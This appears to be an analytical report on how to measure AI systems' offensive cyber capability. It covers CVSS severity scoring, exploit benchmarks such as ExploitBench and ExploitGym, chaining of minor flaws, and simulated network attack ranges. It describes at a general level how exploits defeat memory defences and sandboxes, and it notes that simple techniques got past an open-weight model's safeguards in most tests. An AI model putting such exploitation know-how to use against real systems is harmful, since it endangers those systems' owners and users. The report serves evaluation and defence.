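The constants 6.42 and 8.22 reflect expert judgment, not measurements. FIRST's CVSS committee sorted a set of real vulnerabilities by severity, then adjusted a formula until it roughly reproduced their sorting. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested how closely the formula matches the opinions of the committee's experts. Twelve of them compared 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers then found the set of scores closest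 to the formula's that fully agreed with the experts' combined opinion. The formula's scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The formula is therefore a good summary of what these experts believe about severity. The study did not test whether flaws with higher scores go on to cause more damage.

Under FIRST's rules, raters assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw, so a base score stays the same when AI makes such flaws easier to find. Raters also assume that the software is set up in whatever way the attack needs, so a flaw in a rarely used option can score as high as one that affects every user.

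### The optional metrics and version 4.0

Version 3.1 has two more groups of metrics, both optional. The temporal metrics multiply the base score by factors for the state of exploit code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. The lowest factors are 0.91, 0.95 and 0.92, which together reduce a 9.8 to 7.8. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 would therefore still be rated high even if it had no known exploit, an official patch was available and the evidence that it exists was doubtful.

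The environmental metrics let an organisation answer the base questions again for its own systems. If it runs the vulnerable service with few privileges, so that an intruder could do only limited damage, it can lower all three impacts from high to low, which reduces the score from 9.8 to 7.3. It can also give more or less weight to each kind of damage.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, which FIRST released in November 2023, adds a base metric called attack requirements for circumstances that an attack depends on, such as winning a race between two processes. Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to get around. Raters also now distinguish a victim who only visits a tampered website from one who has to dismiss a security warning. The scope metric is gone, and raters instead record damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems.

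The temporal metrics have become a single threat metric, exploit maturity. Its values are "attacked", "proof-of-concept" and "unreported". If nobody fills it in, the score is calculated as if attackers were already using the flaw. FIRST asks people to label a score CVSS-B if it uses only the base metrics, and CVSS-BTE if it also uses threat and environmental metrics.

FIRST also replaced the formula. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups. It used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe, and experts then chose where medium ends and high begins. FIRST then spread the groups in each severity band over that band's range of scores.

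The last group of metrics, called supplemental, does not affect the score. One of them records whether an attacker could automate an attack across many targets. Another records whether each successful attack yields a lot, as with a central email server, or a little, as with one person's email program. Both are more useful for judging the potential for a mass attack than most of the base metrics are.

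### One PHP flaw, scored 9.8 and 6.3

CVE-2026-7261 is a flaw in SoapServer, a part of PHP that handles structured messages between programs. PHP can keep an object in memory from one request to the next. If a request then fails in a certain way, PHP releases the object's memory but keeps a pointer to it. An attacker might use this use-after-free mistake to corrupt memory, read information or crash the program. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7261* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as 9.8 (critical) under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 6.3 (medium) under version 4.0.

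The change of version explains only part of the gap. PHP's own developers set the 6.3 and rated all the impacts low, as Enginsight's *CVE-2026-7261* shows. The 9.8 comes from a rating with all the impacts high, which Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-7261* gives in full. Under version 3.1, changing only the impacts from high to low lowers the score from 9.8 to 7.3. PHP's developers also recorded limited damage to other systems, and if a version 3.1 rater treated that as a change of scope, the score would be 8.3 instead. Disagreement about the damage therefore accounts for 1.5 to 2.5 of the 3.5 points, and the rest comes from the new version, including its question about attack requirements.

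Other raters disagreed too. Cybersecurity Help's *Use-after-free in PHP* (2026) also uses version 4.0, but records a severe loss of availability and no other damage. The US agency CISA judged the technical impact to be partial, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-7261*. The ratings therefore differ on whether an attacker could take over the system, do limited damage of every kind, or only crash it.

The flaw affects only people who have switched on an option that is off by default, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7261*. Under FIRST's rules, this should not lower the base score, but it may help explain the flaw's low EPSS score. EPSS is a daily estimate of the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days, and Shodan's *CVE-2026-7261* lists it as only about 0.1%, alongside the 9.8. The two numbers are compatible because a very unlikely attack can still do great damage.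 But someone who took the 9.8 as a measure of danger would put this flaw ahead of many that attackers are far more likely to use.

### How far raters agree

Raters can disagree about which combination of answers is worse, or about which answers fit a particular flaw. Mell and colleagues studied the first kind of disagreement by having experts compare combinations of answers that were already filled in. The small differences they found therefore don't imply that two people who read the same bug report will give it the same score. In the PHP case, the raters disagreed about which answers fit the flaw.

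The security company Rapid7 (2023) attributes part of the problem with CVSS scores to assessors' differing interpretations and human bias, but doesn't give a rate of disagreement. When outside reviewers checked ratings by the AI model Mythos Preview, they lowered 31% of those it had given as high or critical to real flaws. That figure includes both the model's errors and ordinary differences of opinion. To separate the two, several reviewers would have to rate the same flaws independently.

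Small scoring disagreements matter most near the boundaries between severity ratings. If one rater scores a flaw 6.9 and another scores it 7.0, they nearly agree, but the flaw enters a count of high and critical flaws only with the second score.

### Why more records are rated high or critical

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of scored CVE records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. People and AI systems may now be finding worse flaws, or the scoring may have changed.

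The share still rose, from 46% to 57%, when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of organisations issuing the records fixed at that of 2025, so a shift towards organisations that tend to give high scores does not explain the rise. The share also rose when they compared the same types of vulnerability, so a shift towards more dangerous types does not explain it either.

With the issuers held constant, the share had already risen from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about 50% in 2026 without any new cause, so only the other seven points or so need explaining.

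AI may be part of that explanation, and Lbath and colleagues consider the trend consistent with AI and other new tools uncovering severe flaws that had stayed hidden. But throughout 2026, records that credit an AI system as the finder had about the same share of high and critical ratings as other records from the same issuers. We would expect a higher share if AI systems found worse flaws than people do. The comparison is weak, however, because AI probably also found many of the flaws in the other records without being credited.

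The same issuer could also have become more cautious in its scoring or moved from CVSS 3.1 to 4.0, and holding the mix of issuers fixed would not reveal either change. The results also depend on which score is used when a vulnerability has more than one. Lbath and colleagues use the issuer's score if there is one, then CISA's, then the National Vulnerability Database's. This rule makes CVE-2026-7261 medium, but a rule that preferred its 9.8 score would make it critical. Some recent Linux kernel records had no score yet, and scoring them could move the latest figure in either direction.

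The severity of published flaws may also depend on which ones finders choose to report. A company with more findings than it can report has good reason to start with the most severe. If many companies did so, severe flaws would make up a larger share of published records even if their share of discovered flaws stayed the same.

The data rule out a change in the mix of issuers as the main cause, but they can't show whether the flaws were worse, raters scored similar flaws higher, or reporting was selective. A blind rescoring would help, with the same raters using one version of the scoring system to score a mixed sample of flaws from 2025 and 2026 without seeing the dates. If the newer flaws still came out worse, higher scoring could not be the reason.

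The number of high and critical flaws rose mostly because the number of records rose. There were about 3,960 records a month from January to October 2025 and 16,949 in October 2026. If we roughly assume that unscored records resemble scored ones, 46% of the records in the earlier period were high or critical, or roughly 1,800 a month, compared with 56% in October 2026, or roughly 9,500. That is about a fivefold increase. The number of records grew by a factor of 4.3, while the share rated high or critical grew by a factor of only 1.2.

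### Adding up severity scores

Weighting each flaw by its severity, for example by adding up CVSS scores, is an obvious way to improve on a plain count, but the total can make several medium-severity flaws look worse than a few critical ones. Ten flaws scored 4.0 total 40, slightly more than the 39.2 for four flaws scored 9.8, though few people would rather have the four critical flaws.

CVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. An 8.0 is worse than a 4.0, but not necessarily twice as bad. This is clearest in version 4.0, where the experts produced a ranking and FIRST then fitted it to the available numbers. Any other set of numbers in the same order would represent that ranking equally well, but adding them up could give a very different total.

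The total severity of a set of flaws depends on the weight given to each rating. Of the OSS Scanner's 45 reports to curl, 44 were rated low and one medium. If low, medium, high and critical flaws count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the reports total 46, equal to more than eleven critical flaws. If they count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the reports total 54, about a twentieth of one critical flaw. Both sets of weights preserve the order of severity, and CVSS gives no reason to prefer either.

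Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which program scores higher. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws high. If its ratings are roughly equivalent to the scanner's, Firefox had more flaws than curl at high or above, at medium or above, and overall. Any weights that rise with severity would therefore give Firefox the higher total. Publishing the number of flaws in each band is simpler than publishing a single weighted total, and more informative because it lets readers make this comparison.

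Better weights would still leave out how many systems run the software. FIRST lists the number of customers among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. A 9.8 in a program on 500 machines adds as much to a weighted total as a 9.8 in a program on five million. Multiplying each score by the number of machines would account for this difference, but the result would again treat an 8.0 as twice as severe as a 4.0. CVSS also rates flaws one at a time, so several minor flaws would add very little to the total even if an attacker could combine them into a serious attack.

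### The defence that CVSS rates severity

FIRST designed CVSS to rate severity and does not claim that the base score measures risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the victim stands to lose. This is a good reply to much of the criticism above, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section on it. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* describes the point as one of the main clarifications in version 3.1 and says that CVSS should not be the only tool used to assess risk.

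According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, suppliers deliberately assume the worst case when they set the base score, and users should then add what they know about real attacks and their own systems. Users who skip this step may fix the wrong flaws first. On this view, the 9.8 for CVE-2026-7261 is a starting point, and an organisation that has never switched on the vulnerable option can disregard that score.

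The reply is fair to CVSS, but it doesn't justify how people use the scores. Filling in the optional metrics takes time and money, and Rapid7 wrote in 2023 that only the base metrics had been used in practice. The environmental metrics also describe one organisation's systems, so no one can fill them in for everybody who runs PHP. A worldwide total of high and critical flaws found by AI therefore has to rely on base scores or similar ratings, with worst-case assumptions about every user.

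## Whether a flaw can be turned into a working exploit

A severity score describes the damage an attacker could do if an attack on the flaw worked. Exploitability describes whether anyone can build that attack and how much effort it would take. Two academic tests from May 2026 measure how often AI models can build working attacks. Like CyberGym, they give every model the same set of known flaws.

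### From a crash to control of a machine

Many of the flaws that AI systems find are memory errors, and the first sign of a memory error is often a crash. An attacker who can trigger the crash can stop the program, but to take over the machine, they have to corrupt the program's memory in a precise way, which usually takes several steps. Along the way, the attacker gains partial abilities, such as reading a little of the program's memory or changing a value in it. Security researchers call these abilities "primitives". The attacker combines weak primitives into stronger ones until the program runs code that the attacker chose.

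Modern software has defences that break this chain. Memory randomisation moves the program's code and data to new places each time it starts, so an attacker who can change memory first has to learn an address. Another defence puts a secret value next to sensitive data and stops the program if that value changes. A sandbox isolates part of a program, so an attacker who controls that part can't reach the rest. Browsers have more than one sandbox, and the attacker has to escape each one.

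Each step of an attack depends on the one before, so few flaws get an attacker through every step. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and at each step an attacker succeeds with half of the flaws that got that far. One flaw in 32, or about 3%, would give the attacker control of the machine.

Similarly, in Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities but built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of a later Anthropic evaluation. Those exploits worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

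### ExploitBench

Older tests counted a model as successful if it made the program crash. Cheng and colleagues point out that a crash shows the bug is reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) replaced the single pass mark with a scale of 16 abilities, from running the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker chooses.

The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. V8 is a hard target, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch, but no ready-made input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. All of V8's normal defences are switched on.

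A program grades the exploits. To prove that it can read memory, for example, the model has to return a random number that the grader has just hidden there. The grader repeats the check three times with memory rearranged, and the model has to pass every time. This rules out exploits with a fixed memory address written into them, which models often submitted. The grader rejected all 429 of these.

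Each model had three tries at each flaw, and this table counts the flaws on which its best results reached each stage:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained a primitive outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
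| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If triggering the flaw counted as success, Opus 4.7 would score about two thirds as high as Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 never reached the top level of exploitation, which Mythos Preview reached 18 times. Most of the difference comes from escaping the sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained a primitive inside the sandbox, while the other three models together escaped in 2 of 41 such cases.

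The results vary somewhat with the set-up. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when the researchers used OpenAI's coding tool instead of their own. Mythos Preview did so with 16 flaws instead of 18 when the researchers added prompts to keep it on track, and with 21 different flaws across the runs with and without those prompts. The gap between the two models remained large despite these changes.

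A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model fully exploited.

Lee and Brumley warn against treating these scores as a success rate for real attacks, because the scores don't cover weaponization. A real attacker needs code that does something useful, avoids security software and keeps its access. The exploit also has to work on machines whose exact software version the attacker may not know. Running code in V8 also doesn't give an attacker control of the machine. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab, and the attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

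The test may also understate what models can do against other software. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, notes that the test includes no easier targets. A model that scores zero on V8 might do well against software with fewer defences.

Some of the results also suggest that experts' judgements of exploitability go out of date, because a flaw can become easier to exploit without any change in the software. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit for one V8 flaw had once discussed a particular way of exploiting it and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. Its exploit worked almost every time, whereas the known public ones depended partly on luck.

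### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software but scores only the final result. Its 898 known flaws are split among ordinary programs and libraries (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (193). The model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but normally not the patch. It succeeds only if it runs code it should not be able to run and uses that code to fetch a secret. Another AI model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

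In the main test, the defences were off and the models had two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120 and GPT-5.4 for 54. No other model did so for more than 15.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17% of the total, but some of the flaws are probably impossible to exploit. The test's authors told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% can lead to code execution when the defences are off. If the figure is 65%, about 584 flaws are exploitable, and Mythos Preview exploited 27% of them.

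Wang and colleagues then turned on standard defences and reran the tasks that each model had solved:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited with defences off | 157 | 120 | 54 |
| Also exploited with defences on | 45 | 21 | 3 |
| Share stopped by the defences | 71% | 83% | 94% |

The defences stopped most exploits, and a larger share of those from weaker models, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 1.3 times to 2.1 times. The count of 157 overstates the danger to well-defended systems, which would have stopped most of those exploits.

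Whether a flaw can be exploited can depend on which defences are switched on. One flaw in V8 caused a crash only in the debugging version, while the normal version gave a harmless error message. With the defences switched off, GPT-5.4 nevertheless worked out how to use the flaw to run its own code, but the exploit failed when the researchers switched them back on. A developer might have thought the flaw trivial from the error message alone, or critical from GPT-5.4's success alone.

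The results also depend on the scoring rule. Models often fetched the secret by using a different flaw from the one they had been given. If those cases count, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are nearly level, with 226 and 210 successes. Wang and colleagues exclude them to compare models on the same flaws. That is sensible for judging whether a given flaw is exploitable, but an attacker doesn't care which flaw gets them in, so the higher totals are arguably a better guide to how much a model could help an attacker.

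A model's failure to exploit a flaw in these tests is weak evidence that the flaw is safe. GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that no other model did, and the models exploited 239 across all runs, including some longer ones. More time also helped Mythos Preview, which was still adding successes when the researchers stopped it after six hours. Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

### Epoch AI's index and later scores

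Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model that good would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

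The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain. Much of its jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a test of attacks on whole networks, and a test on smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. The index also helps to explain why sceptics found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 so similar. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and the best models were already near the maximum score on many of the older tests.

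Being ahead of trend means that a model reached a score early, which doesn't tell us how dangerous that score is. A model that reached the same score in November, exactly on trend, would be just as useful to an attacker.

By August, saturation on CyberGym, which mostly tests whether a model can cause a crash, was easy to see in the scores that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published for its new model in *GLM-5.3*. The models in its table scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym and between 24% and 78% on ExploitBench, where the score is the average share of the 16 abilities that a model achieved. GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym but scored 54% on ExploitBench, well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) names those two as the only models ahead of it.

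The same table gives ExploitGym results for two and six hours. GLM-5.3 exploited 105 flaws in two hours and 130 in six. The two leaders exploited 181 and 216 in two hours, both more than Mythos Preview's result from May. In six hours the better of the two reached 293, about half of the flaws that are probably exploitable. ExploitGym was therefore still hard enough in August to separate the best models, but it may not be for much longer.

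Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 smart contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026 and added up the money each model could steal in simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so no later model can exceed that count. It took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only model that exploited every contract. Measuring exploits in money is appealing because it gives some indication of harm, but one or two valuable contracts can change the total by millions.

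### The comparison with GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 also matters because it is an open-weight model, meaning its developer published the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can run it, and its developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. The company behind a closed model can add safeguards. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's normal safety filters on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to build exploits.

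In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). This difference could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's advantage would run from about −3 to +6 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same flaw would make the comparison even less certain.

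That is good evidence that the two models are close on those tasks. They look less close on ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 had 105 successes in two hours, two thirds of Mythos Preview's 157, although different teams ran the two models. GLM-5.3 seems to be near Mythos Preview at building exploits, but how near depends on the test.

The change from earlier open-weight models is much clearer. GLM-5.1 exploited only four flaws in ExploitGym. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and found it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. About four months later, Fasano and colleagues said such models had arrived.

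Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in this comparison. Safeguards matter less for an open-weight model because whoever runs it can also retrain it to remove them.

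Blanco also reports an objection from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is a short time, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used. Still, the lack of attributed attacks is somewhat surprising if the ability to build exploits leads quickly to attacks.

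### Exploits as a measure of danger

One reason to measure exploits is that attackers can use n-days, vulnerabilities that are already known, without discovering anything new, but they still need a working exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days. A model that is very good at writing exploits but mediocre at finding vulnerabilities could therefore be very useful to an attacker, while one with the opposite strengths would leave the attacker with a lot of work to exploit the bugs it found.

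Discovery also seems to have become common before exploit development did. Lbath and colleagues found that AI systems could find and confirm real vulnerabilities without human help no later than October 2025, and that open-weight models could do so within months. AISLE found that small open models recognise several of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview discovered, which also suggests this, although it doesn't show that they could have found those flaws unaided. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in developing exploits.

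AISLE's result can also support the opposite view. If cheap models can find serious flaws, attackers who already know how to write exploits can get more flaws to use without waiting for a better model. These attackers gain most from new flaws, but a criminal with little training gains most from a model that writes the exploit. A test of exploit development is more useful for judging how much a model helps the less skilled attacker.

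Another objection is that the tests give models too much help. ExploitBench supplies the patch, and Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many patches come with a test that triggers a basic form of the flaw. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers it. Someone looking for a zero-day would start with neither, so the scores don't measure how often a model would succeed without this help. But an attacker exploiting an n-day does have the patch, and a model that had found a new flaw by itself would often have an input that triggers it. The help also does little for the last steps of an exploit. Every model in ExploitBench had the patch, and all but one got no further than the sandbox on nearly every flaw.

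The models may also have memorised published exploits for these flaws. Lee and Brumley's random checks stop a model from copying an old exploit's memory addresses, but not from reusing its technique. Lee and Brumley think the models mostly drew on general techniques, as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

Some users of Mythos Preview disagree with Epoch AI about its strengths. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test its clients' security, found the model extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The disagreement may come from the kind of software tested. XBOW has its own benchmark for web exploits, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym mostly concern memory errors. A high score on those two tests doesn't show that a model can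 exploit every kind of flaw.

On balance, exploit tests show what a new model adds to an attacker's abilities better than discovery counts do. They use a fixed set of flaws, require proof that an exploit works, and can still distinguish between models that look identical on older tests. The most useful results come from tests run with normal defences switched on. But all of these tests measure what a model can do with one flaw at a time in a laboratory.

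### Chains of minor flaws

Real attacks often combine several flaws. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that the model could chain several low-severity bugs, of a kind that would normally sit ignored in a backlog, into a single, more severe exploit. Other leading models found many of the same bugs, described them well and explained why they mattered, but did not complete the chain. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios that the newest models were increasingly able to link minor flaws in this way.

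Cloudflare doesn't say how many chains the model built or how severe they were, so its account shows only that the model can build them, not how often it does. The account is consistent with the ExploitBench results, where most models could gain a first primitive but few could combine primitives into a full attack.

Two flaws can score much higher when chained together than they do separately, as an invented example shows. Flaw A reveals a little information about where a program keeps its data, but only under unusual conditions. Flaw B lets an attacker change a small value in memory, but only if the attacker already knows where it is. Under CVSS 3.1, a rater could reasonably give each flaw a high attack complexity and one low impact, for a score of 3.7 (low). Suppose an attacker can use A to find the right place in memory and B to change a value there, gaining complete control. The combined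 attack is still complex, but its impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, so it scores 8.1 (high).

No rule for combining the separate scores would show how dangerous A and B are together, because that depends on whether A supplies what B needs, and neither score includes that information. Two unrelated minor flaws could have the same average, 3.7, and the same sum, 7.4. The danger of B can also change even if B itself doesn't. If developers fix A, B becomes a minor flaw again, and if someone then finds another leak, B is again part of a serious attack.

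Searching by hand for minor flaws that can be combined into an exploit takes far too long. A backlog of 100 minor flaws contains 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 groups of three. Most combinations are useless, so experts had good reason to ignore the backlog and work on the critical flaws. A model that can test combinations with little effort weakens that reason. It also makes the number of low-severity flaws more relevant to danger, but only when the flaws are in software where an attacker could use them together.

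Chaining doesn't make every minor flaw dangerous. Cloudflare has a separate step in which AI agents trace whether an outsider's input can reach a flaw, and calls this the most important stage of its process. An outsider can't start a chain with a flaw that their input can't reach. To decide which flaws to fix first, a team therefore has to look at the whole system, including which flaws an outsider can reach, what each one would give an attacker, and which defences would still block the attack.

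## Measuring whole attacks instead of single flaws

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. To do serious damage, the attacker also has to find a target that runs the program, move from that machine to more valuable ones, and finish before anyone stops the attack. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, lasting access, credential theft, higher privileges, movement to other machines, and the final objective.

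Suppose an attacker has an exploit for a file-sharing program. They scan the internet for companies that run the vulnerable version and take over one company's server. The server holds no valuable data, but a maintenance script on it contains a password that also works for an administrator's account on another machine. From there the attacker reaches the server that manages every account in the company, and can copy the customer database or lock every computer.

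Only one step of this attack used a software vulnerability, which is fairly typical. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Palo Alto Networks finding that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations. These weaknesses include stolen and leaked passwords, which vulnerability counts leave out.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

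The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a company's protected database. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack has 32 steps, which include stealing passwords, working out how unfamiliar programs function and moving between machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the model gets a standard set of hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text). The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test choosing a target or breaking in.

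AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's attempts were uneven, which the average doesn't show. The three runs it finished account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three finished runs.

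Long attacks are hard partly because getting stuck on any one step ends the attempt. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test one skill at a time, but finished only 30% of its attempts at the range. A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of attacks completed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got past each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and a model that did so 98.4% of the time would finish 60%.

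AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better at this range, since 3 successes out of 10 fit any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But it also finished a second range that the earlier version never had, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on systems that control physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

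By August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range therefore no longer separated the best models very well.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. They spent five months building it with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency.

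| Range | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed the easier range but failed every attempt at this one, so a good score against a weak network doesn't reliably predict results against a stronger one. The two Astra models then went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time. The table omits a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra that a technical fault cut short.

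Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Humans spent five months building the range, and some news coverage misleadingly compared that with the five hours the model took to complete it. Both models also formed and tested hypotheses and wrote their own tools, which AISI calls "original and experimental security research" and had not seen in its ranges before.

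One flaw in the result is that the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. The next version of the range will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who already has access to it.

### What the missing defenders change

None of these ranges has a security team that watches the network and responds. In The Last Ones, the model also faces no penalty for setting off alarms. It can try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine as fast as possible. A well-run company would probably cut off its access within the hour for doing either.

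In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

A rough calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. An attacker who would otherwise never fail then completes all 32 only 19% of the time, and a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on the undefended network finishes about 12%. If the team's chance at each step is 2%, the model finishes about 31%. Correcting a range result for missing defenders therefore requires knowing how good the defenders are, which varies widely. CSIS similarly notes that each link in a chain of exploits gives defenders another chance to catch the attacker.

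Zero Energy partly addresses this problem because it has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices. But Thesis9 notes that because no team responds to the attacks, the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. The simulated company also has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

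### CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's ranges

CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, also requires a model to carry out an entire attack, including planning and recovering from failed steps. It has ten scenarios, and only complete runs count. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores of the two OpenAI models. Epoch AI collected the other scores from the developers' reports after confirming with Irregular that they were comparable.

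| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 37% |
| Mythos Preview | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Its average is much lower because it often failed on other tries at the same scenario.

Irregular also ran shorter tests of single skills, which suggest that some attack skills are improving faster than others. GPT-6 Astra solved every network attack task on every try, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% on evading detection, against Sol's 51%, even though its rate of complete attacks was more than double Sol's. This makes it riskier to assume that a model that succeeds on an undefended network would also succeed on a defended one.

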